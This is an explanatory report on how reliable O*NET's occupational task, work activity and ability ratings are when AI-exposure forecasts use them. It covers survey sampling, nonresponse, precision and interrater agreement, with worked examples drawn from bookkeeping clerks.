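# Reliability of occupational task databases as inputs to AI impact forecasts

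## What the databases contain and how AI forecasts use them

The Occupational Information Network (O*NET) is the US Department of Labor's public database of what people do at work. It divides the American economy into about 900 occupations and describes each by the tasks its workers carry out and the knowledge, skills and abilities they need. Most of these descriptions have numerical ratings. The department built the database for job-seekers, careers advisers and employers, but over the past decade or so economists and AI companies have also used it to forecast how AI will affect jobs. Most such forecasts now start from O*NET's task lists and ratings.

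O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US Department of Labor first published in 1938. Job analysts compiled the Dictionary by visiting thousands of workplaces and recording what they saw, including how much people lifted and how long they stood. It eventually covered more than 13,000 occupations, with a strong emphasis on industrial work, and the department last revised its descriptions in 1991. The public edition of O*NET followed in 1998. It has far fewer occupations and relies largely on questionnaires instead of workplace observation, so nearly all of its ratings are people's opinions of a job.

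### One occupation, from tasks to abilities

Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks are a useful example because there were about 1.6 million of them in the United States in 2024 and they often come up in arguments about office automation. O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 task statements, each a single sentence describing something done in that occupation. The scores given here predate the current release, 31.0, of August 2026. Operating computers with accounting software has the highest importance score, 94 out of 100, followed by checking figures and postings for accuracy at 92. Operating "10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines" still scores 87, and maintaining inventory records scores lowest, at 64.

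Raters score importance from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important), and the website converts the average to a 0-to-100 scale by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100. A score of 94 therefore corresponds to a mean rating of 4.76.

O*NET records the importance, relevance and frequency of each task. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who count the task as part of their job. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, release 29.0 raised the minimum relevance for keeping a task on the list from 10% to 25%. Frequency has seven categories, the highest of which is "hourly or more". The fact sheet *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reproduces the May 2022 data, in which clerks used accounting software hourly or more and checked figures daily.

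O*NET classifies a task as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3 out of 5, and as supplemental otherwise. Of the bookkeeping clerks' 28 tasks, 13 are core and 15 are supplemental. Preparing payroll is supplemental even though its importance score, 93, is the second highest on the list, so fewer than 67% of respondents must have said they do it. Respondents who don't do payroll skip the importance question, so the score reflects only the answers of those who do.

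Task statements are written for one occupation at a time, so they are poorly suited to comparing a bookkeeper with a nurse. Work activities allow such comparisons because they describe work across occupations. They come at three levels of detail, with 41 generalized activities divided into 332 intermediate and then 2,087 detailed ones. For bookkeeping clerks, the highest-scoring generalized activity is working with computers (87), followed by getting information (82) and documenting or recording information (76). Establishing and maintaining interpersonal relationships scores 74, ahead of processing information at 68, while drafting and specifying technical devices scores 2. The detailed activities are much more similar to task statements. One that O*NET lists is "Verify accuracy of financial or transactional data."

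Skills and abilities describe what the work requires of the person. The bookkeeping clerk's essential skills include mathematics, active listening and critical thinking, and time management appears as a transferable skill. The abilities are more basic capacities, such as oral comprehension, mathematical reasoning, near vision and the ability to tell when something is likely to go wrong. Each skill and ability is rated for importance, on the same 1-to-5 scale as before, and for level, which is how much of it the occupation requires. The level scale is longer and has described anchor points. Mathematics might be equally important to a bookkeeper and an actuary, but the actuary needs a much higher level of it.

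These parts come from different people. Incumbents, the people who hold the job, rate its tasks, work activities, knowledge and work context (conditions such as time pressure or telephone use). Occupation experts, who are experienced workers, supervisors or trainers, rate the same things when O*NET recruits from a list, such as an association's, instead of sampling workplaces. Analysts, who are trained raters and do not hold the job, rate skills and abilities from written information. The table shows the usual arrangement, with O*NET's counts for release 31.0.

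| Part of O*NET | How many | What the ratings cover | Usual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task statements | 18,838 in all | Relevance, importance, frequency | Incumbents and occupation experts |
| Work activities | 41 generalized, 332 intermediate, 2,087 detailed | Importance and level, for the 41 only | Incumbents and occupation experts |
| Knowledge | 33 areas | Importance and level | Incumbents and occupation experts |
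| Work context | 57 conditions | Varies with the question | Incumbents and occupation experts |
| Skills | 10 essential, 25 transferable | Importance and level | Analysts |
| Abilities | 52 | Importance and level | Analysts |

O*NET, however, lists analysts as the source of its 2006 task list for legislators. Analysts also maintain the links between tasks and detailed work activities. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that a hybrid of AI and expert judgment now sets the ratings of work styles, such as dependability, for 891 occupations, and a method combining machine learning with experts updated the vocational interests of 871. The forecasts described below use neither the work style ratings nor the vocational interests data.

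### From a task list to an exposure score

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of a task or occupation AI could speed up or do. It is not a forecast of job loss, though newspapers often treat it as one. Most exposure measures, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, found when they reviewed the field, begin by scoring tasks and then aggregate the scores to occupations. In its general form the calculation is a weighted average:

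$$E_o = \frac{\sum_t w_{ot}\,x_{ot}}{\sum_t w_{ot}}$$

Here $E_o$ is the exposure of occupation $o$. The exposure label $x_{ot}$ is 1 if an annotator, either a person or a language model, judged task $t$ to be exposed to AI and 0 if not, though some schemes allow values in between. The weight $w_{ot}$ is how much the task counts in that occupation. The list of tasks comes from O*NET, and the weights usually do too.

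The choice of weights can matter as much as the labels. In an extreme hypothetical case, an annotator marks all 13 core tasks of bookkeeping clerks as exposed and all 15 supplemental tasks as not exposed. The occupation then scores 46% (13/28) if every task counts equally, 47% if tasks are weighted by importance, and 63% (26/41) if core tasks count double. Importance weighting changes the result little because the importance scores are so close together. The choice of weights also affects how individual tasks compare. Under importance weights, payroll, a supplemental task, counts for more than matching order forms with invoices, a core task with an importance score of 78. When core tasks count double, payroll counts for half as much as that task.

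*Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) examined 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 of them (84%) used O*NET data in some way. The review included only methods that can cover the whole range of occupations, so the percentage doesn't estimate O*NET's use across all research on AI and jobs, but the 19 studies do include many of the widely cited measures. The review ranks O*NET among "gold-standard sources", a judgment that should be read with the knowledge that the National Center for O*NET Development paid for the review and employs one of its three authors.

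The main alternative to these databases is job advertisements, and the case against them is fairly strong. Employers write them partly to attract applicants and follow no common standard for what to include. Putka and colleagues concede that advertisements are more current than most of O*NET and show differences between jobs that an occupation-wide average hides.

According to the same review, forecasts use different parts of O*NET. For their task-based measure, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) label task statements and detailed work activities by whether a language model could cut the time needed by at least half, and they give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They calculate three scores for each occupation, which give no credit, half credit or full credit to tasks that would need extra software built around the model.

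Felten and colleagues (2021) built a measure from abilities rather than tasks. They used crowdsourced ratings to link 10 applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modeling, to O*NET's 52 abilities. For each occupation, they then averaged the ratings over abilities, weighting each ability by its importance and its prevalence, with O*NET's level rating as the measure of prevalence. The formula above still holds if $t$ stands for an ability and the label is a number for how closely AI relates to it.

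Usage-based measures start from what people ask AI systems to do. At Anthropic, Handa and colleagues (2025) sorted millions of conversations with the company's Claude models into O*NET tasks and calculated the fraction of each occupation's tasks that appeared, which requires only the task list. Appel and colleagues (2026) extended this work by weighting Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of working time, using O*NET's frequency ratings. At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities and weighted those activities by importance and relevance. O*NET has direct ratings only for the generalized activities, so weights for the intermediate ones have to be derived from other ratings.

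A forecast therefore inherits the errors of a particular group of raters, which the label "based on O*NET data" does not identify. If the analysts share a mistaken idea of how much oral comprehension bookkeeping takes, the error affects the bookkeepers' score in Felten and colleagues' index but not Eloundou and colleagues' weights. If the clerks who answered the questionnaire were unusually likely to do payroll, a supplemental payroll task might pass the 67% mark and become a core one, which would double its weight for Eloundou and colleagues without necessarily changing the ability ratings. Handa and colleagues' fraction uses no importance ratings but depends heavily on which tasks are listed.

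### Agreement, reliability and validity

People confuse three terms in everyday speech that matter for judging whether such ratings are good enough. Interrater agreement is how closely raters' scores for the same item match. Interrater reliability is how consistently raters order and space the items, even if some raters score higher overall than others. Validity is whether a rating measures what its user thinks it measures.

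Suppose two clerks rate the importance of processing payroll, reconciling bank accounts, and operating calculators and typewriters. One rates them 5, 4 and 3, and the other rates them 4, 3 and 2. The clerks disagree on every task but put the tasks in the same order with the same gaps, so their reliability in this sense is perfect. A forecast that uses the ratings as relative weights would barely change if it used one clerk's ratings instead of the other's.

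Suppose three clerks all rate the calculators and typewriters item a 4 because they are thinking of the office they trained in, but a month of observing their work would show that the correct rating is 1. Their agreement on this item is perfect, and if they are also unanimous on the rest of the list, reliability is perfect too. Yet the rating is off by three points on a scale where the largest possible error is four, and no one could detect the error from the ratings alone.

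More raters would not help. An identity that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use in discussing the wisdom of crowds makes the reason plain:

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the group's average $c$ when the true value is $\theta$. The right side is the average squared error of the individual ratings $s_i$, minus their spread around the group's average. With three ratings of 4 and a true value of 1, the individual errors average 9, the spread is 0, and the group's error is 9. If the clerks had said 4, 1 and 1, the individual errors would average 3, the spread would be 2, and the group's error would be 1. Averaging therefore reduces raters' independent mistakes but not the ones they share. Putka and colleagues raise the same problem about experts who judge what AI can do. Pooling their ratings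 reduces the effect of individual quirks but doesn't fix a gap in knowledge that they all have.

O*NET has fields for a standard error and a confidence interval beside each rating, according to the file description in O*NET's *Essential Skills*. The standard error measures how much the average rating might shift with a different sample of similar raters. In the example of the three clerks, it would be zero because all three said 4, and a hundred more clerks with the same memories would also say 4.

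Validity also depends on how the ratings are used. Bookkeeping clerks give complying with laws, policies and procedures an importance of 89, which may be accurate, and receiving, recording and banking cash and checks an importance of 87. These ratings don't show that clerks spend more of the week complying than handling money, but a forecaster who weights tasks by importance and treats the result as a share of working time comes close to assuming that they do.

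## Finding out who gave each rating and how many there were

Bookkeeping clerks' score of 87 for the importance of working with computers probably averages about 20 people's answers, if the survey of clerks met its usual targets. The ratings of their tasks probably come from about 60 people. In occupations that O*NET surveys through lists of experts, both kinds of rating come from about 27 people.

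O*NET either samples workplaces or recruits respondents from lists. The method affects how many people answer each question and whether the published files give a margin of error for the result.

### Sampling workplaces, then employees

RTI International, a research contractor, runs the workplace survey. The plan that O*NET filed with the Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal surveys, describes the procedure for March 2024 to February 2027.

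RTI starts with a commercial list of about 18 million US workplaces and adds official statistics on which industries employ each occupation. Callers lost credibility when they asked hospitals about bricklayers, for instance, so RTI samples only the industries and sizes of workplace where an occupation is most common, provided these employ at least half of its workers. O*NET tested the 50% minimum on 18 randomly chosen occupations. It took data covering at least 80% of each occupation's workers, cut the coverage to 50% and recalculated the averages, which hardly changed and moved in no consistent direction. This result is reassuring about the industries dropped in the test, but the test had no data on workers outside the original coverage.

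Next, RTI groups 30 to 50 occupations that share industries, such as carpenters and plumbers, so that a caller can find several of them in one call. It draws a large random sample of workplaces, then draws a smaller sample from it that favors workplaces likely to employ many people in the chosen occupations. RTI assigns each workplace a list of at most 10 occupations. A caller goes through the list with a contact at the workplace and stops after finding at most five. The contact then numbers the employees in those occupations, and RTI's computer randomly picks up to eight per occupation and 20 per workplace.

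Each of these employees receives the task list for their occupation and one of three randomly assigned questionnaires, on work activities, work context or knowledge. RTI aims for at least 20 respondents to each questionnaire, and O*NET accepts an occupation as complete once each questionnaire has at least 15 usable responses. RTI may stop recruiting when it is clear that an occupation will reach 15 on all three. It also sets targets by region, workplace size and industry, and stops selecting employees from any group that has met its target.

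Because everyone gets the task questions, task ratings are based on about three times as many answers as work activity ratings. Other things being equal, their standard errors are about 42% smaller. The advantage shrinks for less common tasks. If 60 clerks respond and 30% of them do a task, only those 18 rate its importance.

Finally, RTI weights the answers. The starting weight is the inverse of a person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1-in-1,000 chance represents 1,000 workers. RTI then adjusts the weights for people and workplaces that didn't respond, and again so that the mix of industries matches official employment figures. This corrects imbalances in the sample but makes the averages less precise, because a few people can end up counting for a great deal. RTI measures the loss with the unequal weighting effect, the factor by which unequal weights increase the variance of an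 average:

$$\text{UWE}=\frac{n\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents and $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$. RTI redoes the industry adjustment if the effect exceeds 10 for an occupation or if one person has more than 30% of the weight on a questionnaire. These limits are loose, since with an effect of 10, an average from 60 respondents would be no more precise than one from six equally weighted respondents, and an equal share of the weight among 20 respondents would be only 5%.

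### Recruiting experts from lists

O*NET uses occupation experts for occupations that are too rare or too scattered across industries for this procedure, or so new that there are no employment figures to guide it. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had experience with the occupation in the past six months. RTI samples names at random from lists supplied by professional associations, certification bodies and similar organizations, and contacts people directly. Experts complete all three questionnaires as well as the task list, and receive $40, compared with $10 for employees in the workplace survey.

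Random selection stops callers from choosing whom they like, but the sample is random only within the list. A marine engineer who never joined the association may have no chance of being picked. Sampling weights require each respondent's chance of selection from the whole occupation. RTI can't calculate that, so O*NET publishes an unweighted average.

The people on a list may also differ from others in the occupation. In sample records from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), 25 of the 26 expert respondents for fire-prevention and protection engineers had at least 10 years' experience in the work. Newly qualified engineers might well see the job differently, and no weighting adjusts for their absence.

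By the end of 2022, 15,184 experts had taken part in surveys of 553 completed occupations. Every expert receives every question, so each item gets about 27 answers, or slightly fewer after RTI discards unusable questionnaires. That is more than the 20 or so people who rate each work activity in the workplace survey, but less than half the 60 or so who rate tasks. Some occupations have far fewer. Marine engineers and naval architects have only 17 or 18 answers for each work activity, although the plan aims for at least 20 complete sets of answers.

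The number of current occupations rated by experts is harder to determine. The 553 may include some whose ratings O*NET has since replaced with answers from a workplace survey, and the current plan uses experts for occupations that RTI used to reach through workplaces. The plan's precision table allows a rough estimate. It covers 143 occupations surveyed through workplaces in three rounds of data collection, which appear from their numbering to correspond to releases 26.0 to 28.0. Those releases updated 270 occupations, according to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*, which would leave 127, or 47%, rated by experts. Counting the occupations in the current files whose data source is "Occupational Expert" would give an exact figure.

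A method between the other two covers 2.8% of published occupations. When fewer than about 10% of the sampled workplaces employ anyone in an occupation, RTI may add people or workplaces from a special list, such as an association's members. It does weight these answers, assuming that the people or workplaces on the list are equivalent to a random sample of all those it could have found in the usual way.

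### How precise the averages are

The plan reports 95% confidence intervals for the 143 workplace-surveyed occupations. If RTI repeated the survey many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the average it would get by surveying everyone. The half-width is the distance from the published average to either end of the interval. The table gives the plan's figures for ratings with 15 to 25 respondents. The "detectable gap" columns show the half-width multiplied by √2, which is the smallest difference between two occupations that would be statistically significant if both ratings were equally precise.

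| Percentile of half-widths | 5-point scales | Detectable gap | 7-point scales | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | ±0.6 | 0.8 | ±0.9 | 1.3 |
| 75th | ±0.8 | 1.1 | ±1.2 | 1.7 |
| 90th | ±1.0 | 1.4 | ±1.6 | 2.3 |
| 95th | ±1.1 | 1.6 | ±1.8 | 2.5 |

Including the larger samples reduces the half-widths by at most 0.1. The 74 seven-point scales match the level ratings for 41 work activities and 33 areas of knowledge. Each occupation has its own list of tasks, but the table uses the same scales for all 143 occupations, so it apparently leaves out task ratings.

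One interval is easy to check by hand. In the dictionary's sample data, 28 medical and clinical laboratory technologists rated the importance of knowing about law and government. Their average rating was 2.52, with a standard error of 0.2879. The multiplier for a sample of 28 is about 2.05, so the half-width is 0.59 and the interval runs from 1.93 to 3.11. On the website's 0-to-100 scale, the average is 38 and the interval runs from 23 to 53.

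If another occupation has the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.2879 × √2, or 0.41. The averages must then be at least 0.8 points apart, or about 20 points on the website's scale, for the difference to be clear. An occupation that scores 3.0 is therefore indistinguishable from the laboratory technologists on this item, but one that scores 3.5 is clearly higher, by 0.98 points. In the second case the two intervals still overlap, between 2.9 and 3.1, so checking for overlap would wrongly suggest that the occupations are indistinguishable.

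On these figures, a forecaster should treat bookkeepers' 87 for working with computers as tied with a 75 in another occupation. This doesn't apply to comparisons within an occupation, such as bookkeepers' 87 for computers and 68 for processing information, because the same people rated both items. Anyone inclined to give high marks probably did so on both, which would make the difference between the items more precise than either score. The files don't include the correlations needed to calculate how much more precise.

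O*NET considers this precision adequate for general-purpose users who want to distinguish between occupations. It cites earlier research in which intervals of ±1 to ±1.5 points were typical of well-developed seven-point scales. That standard seems generous for importance ratings, because an interval of ±1 covers half their scale.

Task ratings have larger samples, so they should be more precise, and the importance ratings often will be. In the dictionary, one task of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs has an average importance of 4.84 from 62 people, with an interval from 4.70 to 4.98. The frequency ratings for the same task are much less certain. Of 61 people, a weighted 83% said they did it daily, but the interval runs from 50% to 96%. The published standard error is 11.2 percentage points, compared with about 4.8 for a simple random sample of 61. A simple random sample of about 11 people would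 give a similar error to the published one. The estimate is less precise because respondents are weighted unequally and grouped within workplaces.

This uncertainty also affects the time weights that Appel and colleagues derive from these ratings. A further 7% of the drivers (interval 0.8% to 40%) said they did the task hourly or more. If a forecaster counted "hourly" as eight times a day, that 7% would account for about two-fifths of all the times the task is done.

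Sampling error also makes the split between core and supplemental tasks uncertain. For a task that 67% of respondents do, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points with a simple random sample of 60, and about 18 with 27 experts. Weighting would widen the margin for the sample of 60. Tasks with relevance from the mid-50s to the high 70s could therefore change category with a different sample, which would change their weight in Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

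### People who don't respond

Confidence intervals account for random sampling error but not for refusals, which have become much more common. From the survey's start in 2001 to the end of 2022, 68% of eligible workplaces and 63% of selected employees took part. For 2020 to 2022 alone, the rates were 39% and 48%. The table combines the plan's figures with the figures for experts from O*NET's *Response Rate Summary* (2021). The table's last column multiplies the workplace and employee rates, because a worker's answer reaches O*NET only if both the workplace and the worker agree to take part.

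| Period | Workplaces | Employees | Experts | Workplace and employee combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 75% | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 2015–2017 | 68% | 57% | about 60% | 39% |
| 2018–2020 | 55% | 54% | about 60% | 30% |
| 2020–2022 | 39% | 48% | 59% | 19% |

The survey is voluntary, and RTI can't call employees to encourage them to respond, because O*NET promises anonymity and the workplace contact hands out the questionnaires. O*NET's response rate for 2018 to 2020 was 55%, close to the 54% and 51% for two of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' voluntary surveys of employers in 2020. This suggests that RTI isn't doing an unusually bad job, but it doesn't show that the answers are representative.

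How much nonresponse distorts an average depends on two quantities, which O*NET sets out in an earlier analysis of the problem:

$$\text{bias}=p_N\left(\bar X_R-\bar X_N\right)$$

Here $p_N$ is the proportion who don't respond, $\bar X_R$ is the average rating among those who do, and $\bar X_N$ is the average the others would have given. Suppose respondents rate a task half a point higher than nonrespondents would. At the combined response rate for 2012 to 2014, the bias before weighting is about 0.25 points. At the rate for 2020 to 2022, it is about 0.4 points, two-thirds of the typical half-width for a five-point scale. If RTI recruited more people at the same response rate, the half-width would shrink but the bias would not.

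O*NET has investigated nonresponse since 2003 and concludes that it doesn't appear to be a significant source of error. *Nonresponse Analysis* (2020) compares workplaces that took part with those that didn't on characteristics RTI already knew. If such a comparison shows, for example, that large workplaces refuse more often, RTI's weights can correct for that. These comparisons can't measure $\bar X_N$, because people who never returned a questionnaire gave no ratings.

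O*NET's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that people who refuse would have given much the same ratings as similar people who respond. "Similar" here means alike on the variables in the weighting model, which include industry, region, workplace size, urban or rural location and whether the contact had heard of O*NET. None of these variables measures how far a workplace has automated its accounts. If clerks in highly automated offices were less likely to respond, the averages would describe an older way of working, and the weights would correct this only to the extent that automation correlates with the variables in the model. This example is hypothetical, but differences in automation matter to an AI forecast.

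The analysis that O*NET filed with its current plan covers rounds 20 to 22, which by the same numbering correspond to the releases of August 2019 to August 2021. It probably misses much of the fall in response after 2020.

O*NET has responded by planning larger samples of workplaces, if funds allow, and relying more on experts. Larger samples restore the number of answers without changing $p_N$, so a rating can have an adequate sample size and still represent a small minority of those invited. O*NET also plans to test payments, including $25 for workplace contacts and up to $20 for employees who finish the questionnaire. The payment to contacts may not help, because in an earlier experiment with about 10,500 workplaces, offering them $20 had no detectable effect on either workplaces or employees.

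The Office of Management and Budget approved a three-year extension of the survey on November 14, 2024, although the survey plan runs only to February 2027. O*NET has included updated response rates in its past requests, so the next one should show whether the decline has continued. In *Modernizing Federal Workforce Information Tools* (June 2026), the Department of Labor asked for public comments on modernizing O*NET but did not present a new survey plan. The survey has sped up. O*NET used data from incumbents and experts to update 208 occupations in August 2026, compared with 78 a year earlier, and 912 occupations now have such data.

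### Checks to make in the files

The data source field is the first to check, because it affects how to read everything else. For worker-supplied ratings, it distinguishes "Incumbent" from "Occupational Expert". In release 30.3, the sample records for expert-rated work activities give the number of respondents but "n/a" for the standard error, the confidence interval and the "recommend suppress" flag. Removing every rating flagged "Y" therefore leaves these ratings in, however few people gave them. O*NET has since renamed its appendix on these statistics to cover experts as well as incumbents, so it is worth checking whether release 31.0 fills in the missing values.

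Sample size needs checking for each rating, not just each occupation. According to O*NET's *Task Ratings*, the current file covers 911 occupations and gives the number of respondents for each value. An occupation's ratings may also come from different surveys. Release 31.0 updated task ratings for 205 occupations but work activities for only 177, so some forecasts will combine new task data with older work activity data.

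The "recommend suppress" flag marks a worker-supplied rating as imprecise in any of three cases:

- Fewer than 10 people answered.
- Fewer than 15 people answered and all gave the same answer.
- The relative standard error, which for an average is the standard error divided by the average, is above 0.5. For percentages, O*NET uses a version based on logarithms.

The last rule is very lenient for high ratings. An average importance of 4 is flagged only if its standard error exceeds 2, which would put the interval well beyond both ends of the scale. The shuttle drivers' 7%, with its interval from 0.8% to 40%, isn't flagged either. O*NET is stricter with its analysts' ratings of skills and abilities, flagging any standard error above 0.51, or an interval of more than about one point either way. If it applied that limit to workers' ratings with 15 to 25 respondents, it would flag between 5% and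 10% of those on five-point scales and more than a quarter of those on seven-point scales. A forecaster who relies on level ratings would do better to set a limit on the standard error than to trust the flag.

Dropping flagged ratings usually removes little data. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, Yu (2026) compared AI exposure with 21 measures of working conditions from release 31.0, leaving out all flagged ratings. Of the 780 occupations that still had a score, 25 lacked at least one measure. Loan interviewers and clerks lost all eight measures of danger and received no score. The flag may have removed good information here, since a small group of loan clerks who unanimously report no hazards would trigger the second rule and would probably be right.

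A separate file, explained in O*NET's *Appendix 3. Key to Occupation Level Metadata*, describes each occupation's sample as a whole, including response rates, respondents' industries and how long they have been in the job or the occupation. Its "total completed questionnaires" figure combines the different questionnaires, so for an occupation surveyed through workplaces it is about three times the number of people behind any one work activity rating. The percentages are unweighted, so they show who actually answered. If most of the clerks in the sample work in one industry but official figures show clerks spread across many, a few respondents from the other industries account for much of the weight in the ratings.

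## Calculating how far raters agree

Eight analysts rate the abilities each occupation requires, compared with about 60 workers who rate the tasks of a typical occupation. Eight may be enough if their ratings are similar, and the program's contractors check the level of agreement in each new batch. Burgoyne and Reeder (2025), in *O\*NET Analyst Ratings of Occupational Abilities*, analyze the 26th batch, or cycle, in which analysts rated the importance and level of 52 abilities in 78 occupations. They wrote for the National Center for O\*NET Development, which runs the program, but they publish enough detail for readers to check most of their conclusions.

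### Standard deviation and standard error

The simplest measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the ratings that several people give to one item. Dividing it by the square root of the number of raters gives the standard error of the mean (SEM):

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar x)^2}{k-1}}\qquad\qquad \text{SEM}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of raters, $x_i$ is the rating from rater $i$ and $\bar x$ is the average rating. Adding raters reduces the SEM but does not generally reduce the standard deviation.

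In Cycle 26 the median standard deviation was 0.35 and the median SEM was 0.13, for both importance and level. With eight raters and whole-number scores, this is the result when seven analysts give the same score and the eighth differs by one point. Agreement was closer for some occupations, such as tax preparers. O*NET's figures for them have a median standard deviation of zero on both scales, so all eight analysts chose the same score for more than half of the 52 abilities. Agreement was weaker for emergency medicine physicians, whose level ratings had a median standard deviation of 0.83.

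O*NET's rule for flagging analysts' ratings uses a cutoff of 0.51 for the standard error of the mean (SEM), which is 1 divided by 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. With only eight raters, the correct multiplier is about 2.36, so an SEM of 0.51 gives an interval of plus or minus 1.2 points rather than 1.

The rule is easy to satisfy. If four analysts scored an ability 2 and the other four scored it 4, the SEM would be 0.38, and O*NET would publish an average of 3 without a warning, even though no analyst chose 3. No importance rating has broken the rule since Cycle 3. In Cycle 26, 11 of the 4,056 level ratings (0.27%) broke it.

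### Comparing disagreement with chance

A standard deviation of 1 is more serious on a five-point scale than on a hundred-point one. The within-group agreement index, $r_{wg}$, allows for this by comparing the variance of the ratings with the variance that would result if people picked numbers at random:

$$r_{wg}=1-\frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}\qquad\qquad \sigma_E^2=\frac{A^2-1}{12}$$

$A$ is the number of points on the scale, and the formula for $\sigma_E^2$ assumes that a random rater is equally likely to choose any of them. $\sigma_E^2$ is 2 for a five-point scale and 4 for a seven-point scale. An index of 1 means everyone gave the same rating, and 0 means they agreed no more than random raters would.

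Burgoyne and Reeder don't report $r_{wg}$, but their standard deviations are enough to calculate it. The median standard deviation of 0.35 gives an $r_{wg}$ of 0.94 for importance and 0.97 for level. The level value is higher only because its scale is longer. Both values somewhat overstate agreement, since people rarely use a whole scale. If analysts seriously considered only three adjacent points, the variance expected by chance would be 0.67 and the same ratings would give an $r_{wg}$ of 0.81.

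The index also shows that the 0.51 rule is lenient for importance ratings. With eight raters, an SEM of 0.51 corresponds to a variance of 2.08, slightly more than the 2 expected if analysts chose ratings at random on a five-point scale. Roughly half of all importance ratings would pass if they were chosen that way. The absence of importance flags since Cycle 3 is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the small standard deviations are much better evidence. The rule is stricter for level ratings, because 2.08 is only about half the variance expected by chance on a seven-point scale.

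### Reliability for one rater and for several

All of these statistics describe one item at a time. A forecaster who wants to compare items needs to know whether the differences between them are large relative to the disagreement among raters. The table shows made-up importance ratings from three analysts for two abilities, labelled focusing and lifting.

| Occupation | Focusing: ratings | SD | $r_{wg}$ | Lifting: ratings | SD | $r_{wg}$ |
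|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 3, 3, 4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Nurses | 4, 4, 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Carpenters | 4, 3, 3 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Bus drivers | 3, 4, 4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 2, 2, 4 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

The analysts agree closely about focusing, but their ratings for it are almost useless for ranking the occupations, because every rating is a 3 or 4 and which occupations get a 4 depends largely on the analyst. For lifting, the analysts are often two points apart, but all three put carpenters at the top and none rates any occupation below clerks.

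The intraclass correlation (ICC) expresses this as a number. Burgoyne and Reeder use a version from McGraw and Wong (1996) that measures consistency, which is what the C stands for:

$$\text{ICC}(C,1)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R+(k-1)\,MS_E}\qquad\qquad \text{ICC}(C,k)=\frac{MS_R-MS_E}{MS_R}$$

$MS_R$ is the variance of the occupations' averages multiplied by the number of raters. $MS_E$ is the variance left after subtracting each occupation's average and each rater's tendency to score high or low. $\text{ICC}(C,1)$ is the reliability of a single rater, and $\text{ICC}(C,k)$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters.

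Reliability can be zero even when agreement is high. For focusing, where this happens, $MS_R$ and $MS_E$ are both 0.31, so the reliability is 0 with either one rater or three. Reliability can also be excellent when agreement is poor, as it is for lifting, where $MS_R$ is 2.08 and $MS_E$ is 0.08. The reliability is then 0.89 for one rater and 0.96 for three.

The Spearman-Brown formula converts the reliability of one rater, $r_1$, into the reliability of an average of $k$ raters:

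$$r_k=\frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Putting 0.89 and three raters into the formula gives the same 0.96. The formula assumes that extra raters are as good as the existing ones and make independent errors.

Interpreting a reliability coefficient requires knowing whether it describes a single rater or the average of several. If the average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.80, each rater alone has a reliability of only 0.33.

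### Ranking abilities and ranking occupations

Burgoyne and Reeder calculate reliability in two ways. The first measures how consistently the eight analysts order and space the 52 abilities within an occupation. The median is 0.98 for both importance and level. The second takes one ability at a time and measures how consistently analysts order and space the occupations. The median is 0.93 for importance and 0.95 for level. To get enough data for the second calculation, they pool the 965 occupation ratings from Cycles 17 to 26, counting an occupation again each time analysts re-rated it.

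Ordering the abilities within an occupation is fairly easy, since it takes little training to see that a tax preparer depends more on mathematical reasoning than on peripheral vision. O*NET marks a level rating "not relevant" when at least six of the eight analysts give the ability an importance of 1, as they did for tax preparers' peripheral vision. About 17% of the level ratings in the cycle met that criterion. Such obvious contrasts increase the variance between abilities and push the coefficient towards 1.

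Within-occupation reliability could be 0.98 for every occupation even if the ratings could not tell occupations apart. Suppose every job needed the same mixture of abilities, with a lot of oral comprehension, some memorization and very little night vision. Analysts could agree almost perfectly on that mixture, so within-occupation reliability would be close to 1. But any differences they recorded between a nurse and a bookkeeper would be noise, so across-occupation reliability would be 0.

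A forecast that ranks occupations by AI exposure needs the reliability figures calculated across occupations. Felten and colleagues' ability-based index, for example, gives two occupations different scores only because their ability ratings differ. A reliability of 0.98 cited in support of such an index is probably the wrong coefficient.

Results also differ widely between abilities, which the medians do not show. The table gives Burgoyne and Reeder's across-occupation results for six of the 52 abilities. The standard error of measurement is in points on the five-point importance scale.

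| Ability | Importance: one analyst | Importance: eight analysts | Standard error of measurement | Level: one analyst | Level: eight analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static strength | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Written expression | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Oral comprehension | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Memorization | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Near vision | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
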